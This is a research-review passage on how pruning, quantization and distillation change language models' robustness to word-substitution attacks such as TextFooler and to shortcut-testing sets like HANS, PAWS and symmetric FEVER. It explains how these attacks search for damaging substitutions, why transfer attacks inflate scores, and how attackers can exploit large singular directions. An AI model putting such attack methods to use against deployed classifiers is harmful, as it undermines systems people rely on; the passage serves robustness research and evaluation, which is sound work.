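Liu and colleagues looked for sparse models that rely less on shortcuts, which is a different kind of robustness from resisting attacks that search for synonyms. They trained a simple "bias model" that uses only shortcut features, such as how many words two sentences share. The main model's loss is the ordinary classification loss applied to softmax(log p_m + log p_b), where p_m and p_b are the probabilities from the main model and the bias model. When the shortcut already gives the right answer, the combined prediction is good whatever the main model does, so training does little to teach the main model the shortcut.

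With this loss or the ordinary one, subnetworks of BERT kept 95% of the full model's performance on familiar data at sparsities up to 70%, but did much worse at 90%. Increasing the sparsity gradually from 70% to 90% during mask training raised MNLI accuracy at 90% sparsity from 72.6% to 76.8%.

The full RoBERTa-base model scored 68.3% on HANS, a challenge set for word overlap, after ordinary training and 76.2% after fine-tuning with the shortcut loss. A 50% sparse subnetwork found with the same loss scored 75.2%, so the gain comes from the loss, and moderate pruning mostly preserves it. At 70% sparsity, the subnetwork's score fell to 68.6%, although gradual pruning raised it to 72.0%.

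### Why compressible networks may be easier to attack

The experiments above don't explain why some sparse models are fragile. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for networks whose weights are concentrated in a few structures. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In a network with neuron compressibility, a few rows of the matrix, each of which feeds one neuron, hold most of the total weight. In a network with spectral compressibility, a few of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions, are much larger than the rest. Both properties make a network easy to shrink, because an engineer can drop the small rows or directions with little loss.

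An attacker can aim a disturbance at the directions with large singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a matrix with singular values 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36 both have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of about 2. The first matrix leaves a disturbance of length 0.1 unchanged in length in every direction. The second shrinks it to 0.036 in three directions but stretches it to 0.19 in the fourth, which is the direction an attacker will choose.

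Barsbey and colleagues make this general. Let W be a matrix with h singular values. Suppose that dropping all but the k largest removes a share ε of their sum, and that the k-th largest equals (1 − β) times the largest, σ₁. Then

σ₁ ≤ ((1 − ε) / (1 − β)) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The proof is short. The k largest values add up to (1 − ε) times the total, and each is at least (1 − β)σ₁, so k(1 − β)σ₁ is at most (1 − ε) times the total. The total can't exceed √h · ‖W‖_F. With the overall size fixed, the limit on σ₁ rises as k shrinks, meaning that fewer directions dominate. A similar result for neuron compressibility covers attacks that change every input number by a small amount.

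To bound a whole network, they multiply the limits for its layers and correct for how far the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a classifier with two possible answers, they prove that

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + δ · L · ‖C‖

where δ is the largest disturbance the attacker may use, L the limit on how much the network can amplify it, and ‖C‖ the size of the final layer's weights. This is an upper limit, so a higher value permits more damage but does not guarantee it. Barsbey and colleagues also have lower limits for single layers, and in a small network the bound correlated closely with the measured harm (0.947).

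The experiments used images. Training networks to concentrate their weights in fewer rows lowered their accuracy under attack, including in a transformer that classifies images and in networks with adversarial training. Most of the comparisons were between networks that had been made compressible but not yet pruned, so the weakness was present before pruning, and it persisted after it. Fine-tuning after pruning made it worse, because robustness deteriorated much faster than clean accuracy.

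These results do not settle what happens in BERT. The proofs cover simple layered networks without attention and small, continuous changes to the input, whereas a word substitution replaces one word's vector with another's in a single jump. They also do not cover magnitude pruning, whose scattered deletions need not concentrate weight in a few rows or directions. Head pruning is closer to the cases they cover because it removes whole structures. If it removes only the weak heads, the strong directions remain, which would be consistent with the nearly unchanged score that Xu and colleagues measured. To test this explanation on language models, researchers would need to measure the singular values and row sizes of BERT's layers before and after pruning, and check whether they predict which models TextFooler fools most often.

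## Quantized models under attack

Xu and colleagues found that post-training quantization raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI under the TextFooler attack from 8.1% to 40.2%, but retraining removed the gain. Later studies disagree about whether quantization protects a model, partly because of how researchers ran the attacks.

### How 8-bit quantization works

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so quantization spreads those values evenly over the range of the numbers it replaces. The usual mapping is

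r = S(q − Z)

where r is the original number, q is the whole number that the computer stores, S is the scale (the distance between neighbouring steps), and Z is the zero point, the whole number that stands for zero. If the original numbers run from d_min to d_max and the stored ones from q_min to q_max, then

S = (d_max − d_min) / (q_max − q_min)

To store a number, the computer divides it by S, adds Z and rounds to get q. Suppose the activations in one layer run from −1.0 to 4.1 and q runs from 0 to 255. Then S is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 and Z is 50. An activation of 0.339 becomes 16.95 + 50, which rounds to 67 and stands for 0.02 × 17 = 0.34. In the right half of this invented example, one large value has raised the top of the range to 24.5, so S is 0.1 and Z is 10.

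| Activation | Stored as (range −1.0 to 4.1) | Stands for | Stored as (range −1.0 to 24.5) | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.339 | 67 | 0.34 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 0.349 | 67 | 0.34 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 0.351 | 68 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.4 |

Rounding erases the difference between the first two activations but magnifies the difference between the last two, from 0.002 to 0.02 with the narrow range and to 0.1 with the wide one. Q8BERT uses the special case in which Z is 0 and S is the largest absolute value divided by 127.

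Post-training quantization leaves these rounding errors uncorrected, whereas quantization-aware training lets the weights adjust to them.

Weights are the same for every text, so an engineer can compute their scale once, but activations change with the text. Static scaling estimates the range of the activations in advance, often from sample texts, while dynamic scaling measures it as the model runs. The neural network library PyTorch offers both. Zafrir and colleagues used dynamic scaling for the post-training quantized model they compared with quantization-aware training. Xu and colleagues cite that work for their own post-training quantized model but do not state how they scaled its activations.

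Dynamic scaling can make a model's output for one text depend on the other texts in its batch, the group that the model processes together. According to a reply in *Whether Activation quantize dynamically during dynamic quantization*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, the software finds the minimum and maximum activation for every batch. If one text produces an unusually large activation, the range widens and the software rounds the other texts' activations more coarsely. A text whose two most likely answers are nearly tied could then get different labels in different batches. The reply does not cover how often this happens.

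Extreme activations also reduce clean accuracy. *Zero-Shot Dynamic Quantization for Transformer Inference* (2022) found that ordinary 8-bit quantization lowered BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI from 83.7% to 82.3%, and that adjusting the cut-off for extreme values raised it to 83.5%. Xu and colleagues' quantized model lost 3.8 points on MNLI, compared with 1.4 for this ordinary 8-bit model, so rounding probably disturbed their network more than usual.

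### BERT and DistilBERT under three attacks

In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) quantized fine-tuned BERT-base and DistilBERT models with dynamic 8-bit scaling. Their datasets were SST-2 and MR (film reviews labelled positive or negative) and Emotion (tweets labelled with feelings such as sadness or fear).

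Quantization hardly changed clean accuracy. The largest loss was 0.7 points, for BERT on Emotion, and DistilBERT gained 1.1 points on MR. BERT's file shrank from 418 to 173 megabytes. Storing every weight in 8 bits would have cut it to about 105, so part of the network, probably the table of word vectors, stayed at 32 bits.

They used 1,000 test texts and three attacks. The table gives after-attack accuracy in percent.

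| Model | Attack | SST-2, original | SST-2, quantized | Emotion, original | Emotion, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 5.99 | 27.00 | 2.00 | 19.90 |
| BERT | PWWS | 12.00 | 55.70 | 6.90 | 29.30 |
| BERT | PSO | 6.96 | 16.04 | 7.78 | 13.53 |
| DistilBERT | TextFooler | 3.69 | 26.95 | 1.51 | 15.71 |
| DistilBERT | PWWS | 14.20 | 45.50 | 5.40 | 27.30 |
| DistilBERT | PSO | 6.96 | 16.54 | 5.66 | 9.74 |

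The quantized model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 18.7 points on average. The gain depended heavily on the attack. Under PWWS it was between 22 and 44 points, but under PSO it was never more than 10.

Neshaei and colleagues also compared quantization with adversarial training. They used TextFooler to alter 10% of the training data, added the altered examples to the training set, retrained BERT and attacked it with TextFooler. On Emotion, adversarial training raised after-attack accuracy from 2.00% to 5.25%, while quantization raised it to 19.90%. On MR, adversarial training raised it from 5.25% to 18.70%, and quantization to 41.65%. They conclude that quantization is substantially more effective and adds no computation during training. They do not report the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models.

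### Texts that were made to fool another model

Neshaei and colleagues write that they generated adversarial examples and then gave them to both the quantized and the original models. In one example, "much of the way, though, this is a refreshingly novel ride" became "practically of the direction, though, this is a refreshfully novel twit". BERT labelled the altered sentence negative, while the quantized BERT labelled it positive. The procedure appears to be a direct attack on the original model and a transfer attack on the quantized one.

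A transfer attack would raise the quantized model's score even if that model were no harder to fool than the original. TextFooler stops as soon as the original model's answer changes, so many of its altered texts fool that model only narrowly. Suppose its substitutions lower the original model's probability for "positive" from 90% to 48%. Rounding shifts the quantized model's probabilities slightly, so it might give the same text 52%, which the test would count as a success for the quantized model. A direct attack would have kept the substitutions and gone on to the next word.

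Rounding also changes some barely correct predictions to wrong ones, but this test contains few such cases because TextFooler had already made the original model misclassify almost every text. Random differences between the two models therefore mostly raise the quantized model's score.

On SST-2, TextFooler changed BERT's answer on roughly 880 of 1,000 sentences, and the quantized BERT classified 270 of the 1,000 resulting texts correctly. Some of those 270 may never have fooled the original BERT, so the quantized model got between 17% and 31% of the successful adversarial texts right. Distilled students in *RoSearch* correctly classified more than half of the texts that had fooled BERT, yet were easier to fool than BERT under direct attack. The quantized model could therefore score 27.00% on transferred texts without being any more robust than BERT.

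The comparison with adversarial training may be unfair for the same reason. Neshaei and colleagues do not say which model TextFooler queried when they tested the adversarially trained BERT. If it queried that model directly, the 5.25% score comes from a direct attack and the 19.90% score from a transferred one.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial images made for a full-precision classifier seldom fool its quantized version, and that they also transfer poorly between versions with different bit widths. *TREND* (2020) reports that storing the input image in one or two bits sharply reduces the success of transfer attacks. Text classifiers do not round their input this way, so the 2019 result is closer to the BERT case.

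Transfer probably does not explain the 40.2% that Xu and colleagues measured. They describe TextFooler as querying the model and report a separate query count for each model, whereas a single set of texts made against the teacher would have only one. The separate counts are good evidence that they attacked the quantized models directly, although they do not describe that procedure in detail.

### Why a quantized model might resist a direct attack

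The regularizing effect that Xu and colleagues proposed could explain why retraining reduced robustness, since retraining would let the model overfit again. But reducing overfitting should not lower accuracy on new data, and clean accuracy fell. Quantization-aware training imposes the same 8-bit limit while the model learns, when a regularizer normally acts, yet the resulting model was slightly less accurate under attack than the teacher.

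Neshaei and colleagues give a different reason, that lower precision makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input. In the worked example, rounding erased the difference between 0.339 and 0.349 but enlarged the difference between 0.349 and 0.351, so it does not consistently reduce changes. Replacing a word changes its entire vector, and most of the resulting differences are probably much larger than one rounding step. The 8-bit models that Xu and colleagues trained during or after quantization had the same number of rounding steps and kept only 6.8% to 7.5%.

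Quantization may also interfere with the attacker's search. The 2019 image study found that quantization alone protects poorly and that rounding the activations can cause "gradient masking". Many image attacks use the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the model's error. Rounding can make the gradient useless, so the attack fails even though damaging changes exist and another method could find them.

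TextFooler does not use gradients, but it relies on small differences in probability to rank words and compare candidates. Deleting an important word may lower the probability of the correct answer by only a few points. If rounding shifts each probability by about as much, the ranking becomes partly random. When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of words, BERT's after-attack accuracy on film reviews was more than 50 points higher. A badly disrupted ranking could therefore produce a gain as large as the one Xu and colleagues found.

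Dynamic scaling could add to the noise if the attack software sends altered texts in batches, because each text's probability would then depend on the other texts in its batch. But noise can also help the attacker. TextFooler tries up to 50 replacements for each word, and random shifts give each replacement another chance of changing the answer. Neither BERT study measured how noisy the probabilities were or how the attack grouped its queries.

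Of these explanations, a misled search is the most plausible for the 40.2%, because it would let a fragile model score well. The search worked again after retraining, perhaps because retraining adjusted the weights to the rounding and made the probabilities reliable enough to guide the attack. Researchers could test this by attacking the quantized model using the word ranking from the full-precision teacher. If the quantized model's accuracy fell to about the teacher's, the original score came from a misled search.

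### Direct attacks on quantized models of code

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), who also compared distilled code models, attacked quantized ones in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*. They compressed CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three transformers of different designs, for clone detection, vulnerability detection and writing short descriptions of code. Their four attacks query the target model to rename variables and other identifiers.

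The researchers quantized each model after fine-tuning, storing the weights as 8-bit integers or 8-bit floating-point numbers. They set the activation scale using the validation data and then froze it, so the result did not depend on the batch. Among the versions whose accuracy had dropped by no more than 5%, they chose the one with the best balance of size and accuracy. On clone and vulnerability detection, the chosen quantized models were within about one point of the originals.

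Across three models, three tasks and four attacks, the quantized model was harder to fool than the original in eight of 36 comparisons (22%). Pruned models were harder to fool in 12% of their 36 comparisons, and distilled models in none of their eight. If quantization made no difference, the quantized model would be harder to fool about half the time. The comparisons share models and datasets, so they are not independent, but the result is clearly unfavourable to quantization.

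A win rate does not measure how large the differences were. In some cases, quantization still harmed robustness the least of the three methods. When ALERT attacked CodeBERT on clone detection, it succeeded 9.7% of the time against the quantized version, 16.8% against the pruned one and 97.1% against the distilled one. On vulnerability detection, however, the pruned model was harder to fool than the quantized one.

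Awal and colleagues attacked the quantized models directly and kept the scaling fixed, so neither attack transfer nor batch-dependent scaling can have raised the scores. They found no general benefit from quantization. This does not directly contradict the study by Xu and colleagues, because the models and tasks differ and the attacks rename identifiers, whereas TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. However, the result makes general protection of transformers by 8-bit storage unlikely.

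### Quantized models that write code

Results are more mixed for larger models that generate programs. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, three each from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families. They used bitsandbytes, a library that fixes the scaling in advance, to quantize the trained models. Each model wrote Python programs for 378 problems from the MBPP set and 164 from HumanEval, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The researchers also scored the programs on extended versions of both sets, which have many more tests.

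Fang and colleagues altered the problems in three ways, by capitalizing up to five letters, replacing some words with WordNet synonyms (each eligible word with a probability of 15%), or translating the problem into German and back. They describe these as adversarial attacks, but the changes were random and did not depend on the model's answers. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to ordinary rewording, and an attacker who searched for wording that makes the model fail could do far more damage.

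They scored each comparison with a relative robustness score:

RRS = (original's clean pass rate − its pass rate after the change) / (quantized model's clean pass rate − its pass rate after the change)

A value above 1 means that the quantized model lost fewer points. In their results table, the comparisons divide as follows.

| Problem set, including the extended tests | Comparisons | Quantized model more robust | Original more robust | No difference |
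|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 72 | 43 | 25 | 4 |
| HumanEval | 54 | 22 | 29 | 3 |
| Both | 126 | 65 | 54 | 7 |

The abstract reports that quantized models were more robust in 51.59% of cases (65 of 126). The conclusion gives 59.72%, which matches the share on MBPP alone (43 of 72). The original models were more robust on HumanEval. The overall margin of 65 to 54 is small enough to arise by chance, especially since each problem counts twice, once with the ordinary tests and once with the extended ones.

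The score also has weaknesses. It compares only the percentage points each model loses, although Fang and colleagues present it as accounting for different starting levels. If the original falls from 60% to 50% and the quantized model from 30% to 22%, the score is 1.25 in favour of the quantized model, even though that model lost 27% of the problems it had solved and the original lost 17%. Small losses can also produce extreme scores. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a score of 5.0 could mean that the original lost five problems and the quantized model lost one.

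Fang and colleagues report that models of one to three billion parameters usually gain robustness from quantization, while those above seven billion often lose it. On MBPP, the smallest LLaMA model was more robust after quantization in all six comparisons and the largest in none. Other model families fit this pattern less well. For DeepSeek, the middle model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was the one that gained in all six.

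Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights. At the higher noise levels, most quantized models kept solving problems after the originals had begun to fail, and the researchers took this as further evidence that quantization makes models more robust. But the procedure added noise only to parameters that have gradients, and PyTorch computes gradients only for floating-point numbers, so weights stored as integers may have received none. Even if they did, random noise in a model's weights is a different threat from an attacker who rewrites its input.

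## Distilled and pruned models on test sets built to defeat shortcuts

Unlike a word-substitution attack, a challenge set tests for one particular shortcut and gives every model the same examples.

Shortcuts come from the way people make training data. When an MNLI annotator wrote a hypothesis using only words from the premise, the premise usually entailed it, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever it sees this pattern will be right most of the time.

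### HANS, PAWS and symmetric FEVER

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) targets this word-overlap shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced HANS, reports that the shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 MNLI training pairs and the wrong one in 261. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

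One HANS example has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", which uses the same words but does not follow. In other examples, the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced", or a whole clause, such as "The actor slept" from a sentence that begins "If the actor slept".

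For each of these three patterns, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which the shortcut works and five in which it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, using nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order so that a model could not infer the answer from an absurd sentence. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment". A model that always follows the shortcut gets every entailment example right and every non-entailment example wrong, and scores 50%. The BERT model they tested came close to this, with almost perfect accuracy on the entailment examples and accuracy far below chance on the non-entailment examples, including 0% on those that swap subject and object.

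PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its 108,463 sentence pairs share most of their words. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain identical words but are not paraphrases. According to *ParaFusion* (2024), some pairs were made by swapping words, with a language model keeping each sentence natural. Others were made by translating sentences into another language and back, which produced true paraphrases with a different word order. Human raters judged the results. Models trained on older datasets scored below 40% on it, but 85% once their training data included PAWS pairs.

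*Mind the Trade-off* (2020) points out that models trained on QQP do worse than random guessing on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Most of those pairs are not duplicates, so a score well below 50% means that the model is following the shortcut to wrong answers. A model that lost all ability and guessed at random would score higher.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a model reads a claim and a passage of evidence from Wikipedia, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Certain words in a claim tend to go with certain labels, so a model can do well without using the evidence. To prevent this, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced a symmetric test set, in which each claim and each piece of evidence appears with each label (*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, 2019). This invented example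 shows how this works.

| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge never reopened. | The bridge reopened in 1951. | Refutes |
| The bridge never reopened. | After the flood, the bridge stayed closed for good. | Supports |
| The bridge reopened. | The bridge reopened in 1951. | Supports |
| The bridge reopened. | After the flood, the bridge stayed closed for good. | Refutes |

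A model that has learned that "never" signals a refuted claim gets the first row right and the second wrong. Any model that reads only the claim must give the same answer in both rows, so it can get at most two of the four right.

### Fixed sets and adaptive attacks

A direct attack generates new texts for each model. The HANS examples predate the compressed models and are not adapted to any model's weaknesses, so scores are easier to compare. The labels are also more reliable because a sentence template or a human judge determines the correct answer, whereas a chain of synonym swaps can change it unnoticed.

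A fixed test set measures only the weaknesses its designers thought of. A model can pass HANS and still fail when someone replaces "funny" with "laughable". Developers can also train on examples of the same kind, which raised scores on PAWS from below 40% to 85%. The higher score does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped using other shortcuts.

### What pruning and distillation did to the scores

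Du and colleagues (posted 2021, published 2023) compared compressed versions of BERT-base on all three kinds of test. They trained every model for five passes through the data with the same learning rate and averaged three runs. The two distilled models were DistilBERT and MiniLM, which are the same size and both learned from BERT during pretraining. Du and colleagues also reported three head-pruned versions, each with 28 heads removed.

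| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (teacher) | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| Magnitude pruning, 20% sparsity | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.182 |
| Magnitude pruning, 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.204 |
| Magnitude pruning, 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.266 |
| Magnitude pruning, 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.249 |
| Head pruning, version 1 | 84.1 | 55.5 | 1.172 |
| Head pruning, version 2 | 84.2 | 53.7 | 1.250 |
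| Head pruning, version 3 | 84.0 | 55.3 | 1.176 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.289 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.309 |

At 40% sparsity, the pruned model lost 0.2 points on MNLI and 5.1 on HANS. The teacher scored only 9.8 points above the 50% that a model would get on HANS by using the shortcut alone, so pruning removed about half of that margin. DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 on HANS, nearly all of the margin.

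Removing heads lowered scores by 4.3 to 6.1 points on HANS and by almost nothing on MNLI. Xu and colleagues removed more than twice as many heads and found no loss under TextFooler, but the floor effect could have hidden one. The two tests also measure different weaknesses, so both results could be right.

Relative bias expresses how much worse a compressed model's gap is than its teacher's. For each model,

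gap = (ordinary accuracy − challenge-set accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

and relative bias is the compressed model's gap divided by the teacher's. BERT's gap on MNLI and HANS is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290. For the model with 40% sparsity it is (84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0 = 0.349, and 0.349 / 0.290 is about 1.20. A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy on the challenge set than the teacher does.

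The ratios in the pruning rows can be reproduced from the accuracies in the table, but some in the distilled rows cannot. DistilBERT's accuracies give 1.304, while Du and colleagues report 1.289, a difference too large to come from rounding. They may have averaged the ratio over the three runs instead of calculating it from the average accuracies. DistilBERT's ratio is well above 1 either way.

Relative bias can be misleading when HANS accuracy is near chance (50%), so the accuracies themselves are a safer guide. Going from 60% to 70% sparsity lowered accuracy on both MNLI and HANS, yet relative bias fell from 1.266 to 1.249. HANS accuracy could barely fall further, so most of the change came from the lower MNLI accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two. Similarly, MiniLM beat DistilBERT on both tests but has the higher relative bias.

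### FEVER and QQP

Compression did less harm on the other two tasks.

| Model | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia | PAWS, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 90.9 | 48.9 | 34.7 |
| 40% sparsity | 86.4 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 90.5 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| 70% sparsity | 85.9 | 56.6 | 63.3 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 30.7 |
| DistilBERT | 84.5 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 34.6 |
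| MiniLM | 84.2 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 89.9 | 46.8 | 31.0 |

At 40% sparsity, relative bias was 1.051 on FEVER and 1.049 on QQP. For DistilBERT it was 1.183 on FEVER but only 1.006 on QQP, because it did almost as well as BERT on PAWS. Much of the excess above 1 in Du and colleagues' three-task average of relative bias comes from HANS.

Several of these differences could be noise. Each symmetric set has 712 examples and the Quora part of PAWS has 677, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing both models on the same examples makes their difference somewhat more precise than that, but scores also vary between training runs. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), BERT-base scored 55.1 on a symmetric FEVER set, with a spread of 1.5 points between runs. The pruned model's losses of 1.7 and 0.5 points on FEVER are therefore weak evidence, while DistilBERT's losses of 7.0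 and 4.1 are too large to dismiss as noise. The pruned model's 2.3-point loss on the Wikipedia part of PAWS is more reliable because that set has 8,000 pairs.

### Easy and hard examples

To find out where pruned models go wrong, Du and colleagues used an existing split of the MNLI development set, based on a classifier trained only on the hypotheses. The 5,488 examples this classifier got right are "easy", since a shortcut is enough to solve them, and the 4,302 it got wrong are "hard". The shortcut lies in the wording of the hypothesis and need not involve overlap with the premise.

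| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sparsity | 91.0 | 74.9 | 16.1 |
| MiniLM | 90.9 | 73.2 | 17.7 |
| 85% sparsity | – | – | 22.7 |

As Du and colleagues increased sparsity from 20% to 85%, accuracy fell faster on hard examples than on easy ones. They conclude that compressed models overfit the easy examples, and add that these models tend to be overconfident on them.

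A widening difference suggests greater reliance on wording, because the classifier that never saw a premise would score 100% on the easy half and 0% on the hard half. But Du and colleagues give no score for the full-size BERT on this split, so the share of the 16.1 points that comes from pruning is unknown. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and pruning may remove the ability to solve difficult examples before easier ones. Training became unstable beyond 70% sparsity, so the 85% figure comes from a model that had already lost much of its ordinary accuracy.

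Du and colleagues also used the pruned models to find hard examples without the hypothesis-only classifier. They measured how much each example's loss varied across five levels of sparsity and labeled those with high variance hard. These labels matched the existing split on 82.8% of examples, compared with 56% for labeling every example easy, and they based their repair method on this approach.

### Luck in the HANS scores

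BERT models trained the same way can differ widely on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI.

HANS has six categories of 5,000 examples, one for each combination of shortcut pattern and correct label. Scores were fairly stable on five of them. The sixth contains pairs like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, in which the words match but in a different order and the correct label is "non-entailment". Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on this category and from 0% to 66% on the pairs that swap subject and object. BERT's 0% on these swaps in the original HANS study was one of many possible results.

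This category makes up one sixth of HANS, so its 50-point range across 100 runs amounts to about 8 points of the overall score. The pruned model lost 5.1 points at 40% sparsity. Luck is a weaker explanation for that loss than the 8-point range suggests, because the range includes the most extreme runs, and Du and colleagues compared averages of three.

If scores follow a bell curve, the range over 100 runs is about five standard deviations, so the standard deviation is roughly 1.7 points. The difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 5.1-point loss would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

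However, the scores may not follow a bell curve. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on the same 100 models, which found that models relying on the shortcut and models generalizing better form two separate groups. In the worst case, half the runs would score 5% on the unstable category and half would score 55%. The standard error would then rise to about 3.4 points, so chance could plausibly explain a 5.1-point loss, but DistilBERT's 8.6-point loss would still be 2.5 standard errors from zero.

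Every compressed model scored below BERT on HANS, and the scores fell steadily as sparsity increased. This is evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than it might seem because every comparison uses the same average of three runs of BERT, the teacher. If those runs scored unusually high by chance, every compressed model would look worse. The large test set doesn't rule out chance either, because its 30,000 examples come from only 30 templates, and a model that mishandles one template tends to get most of its 1,000 examples wrong.

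Xu and colleagues' study of loyalty found that DistilBERT gave the same label as its teacher on 88.9% of MNLI inputs, but it had no uncompressed model for comparison. McCoy and colleagues' 100 full-size models provide that comparison. Pairs of them agreed on an average of 93.1% of the MNLI development set. Two fine-tuned copies of BERT therefore disagree on about 7% of inputs, compared with 11% for BERT and DistilBERT. The two figures come from different parts of MNLI, but they suggest that more than half of DistilBERT's disagreement with its teacher would have appeared without compression.

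### A stronger teacher

Because BERT scores low on HANS, its results don't show how far a better model's score can fall. Li and colleagues, whose pooled TextFooler test compared distilled students, also tested RoBERTa models on HANS and the Quora part of PAWS.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS, Quora (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.2 | 78.2 | 91.5 | 43.3 |
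| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | 83.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 34.8 |

DistilRoBERTa lost 6.4 points on MNLI and 19.6 on HANS. Its relative bias would be 2.26, compared with 1.3 for DistilBERT, mainly because RoBERTa-large itself has a much smaller gap. On QQP, the two models are almost equal on ordinary data but 8.5 points apart on PAWS. The HANS difference is more than twice the range that the unstable category could produce in 100 BERT runs, so luck in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain it.

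This comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation, because the models also differ in size. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and DistilRoBERTa has six. RoBERTa-base, which has 12, scored 68.3% on HANS in the pruning experiments of Liu and colleagues, about halfway between the other two models' scores. When Li and colleagues trained DistilRoBERTa further with RoBERTa-large as its teacher, its HANS score rose to between 61.2% and 68.6%, depending on the method. The method that did best on HANS scored only 35.2% on PAWS, so the improvement on HANS did not carry over to PAWS.

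### AdvGLUE and larger models

A fixed test set can also consist of texts that attacks have already altered. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) describes AdvGLUE, a benchmark made by running 14 attacks on GLUE tasks. Crowd workers checked the altered examples, which leaves fewer where a substitution changed the correct answer. Because the texts are fixed, AdvGLUE is a transfer test for any later model.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, used it to test compressed versions of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba. They applied two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which remove half of the weights without lengthy retraining. Each method ran once with free choice of weights and once with a "2:4" pattern, which deletes two weights in every group of four so that hardware can exploit the gaps. AWQ and GPTQ store weights in 4 bits, while SmoothQuant stores both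 weights and activations in 8. The distilled models were two Minitron students of Llama, made by removing layers or narrowing them before distillation, and Low-Rank Clone, a student of Qwen.

Von Rad and colleagues' robustness score has two equally weighted parts. One covers altered text, using AdvGLUE and a set of reworded instructions, and the other covers unfamiliar material, using requests that call for a tool (ToolE), product reviews and invented medical cases. Each part is a percentage of the uncompressed model's score, so 100 means no loss. The AdvGLUE columns below give raw scores, which combine accuracy on the altered texts with the attack success rate. The paper prints the formula for these raw scores with a sign that would make high scores bad, but treats high scores as good everywhere else.

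| Method | Llama, AdvGLUE | Llama, robustness kept | Qwen, AdvGLUE | Qwen, robustness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 44.2 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 |
| Wanda | 35.0 | 84.3 | 40.6 | 96.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 21.3 | 73.4 | 37.6 | 97.4 |
| SparseGPT | 40.9 | 93.0 | 43.6 | 96.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 36.6 | 82.3 | 39.0 | 96.6 |
| AWQ | 46.6 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 101.6 |
| GPTQ | 42.3 | 97.2 | 49.4 | 102.9 |
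| SmoothQuant | 48.1 | 98.2 | 44.9 | 104.1 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 40.1 | 83.8 | – | – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 36.4 | 79.1 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 42.9 | 101.5 |

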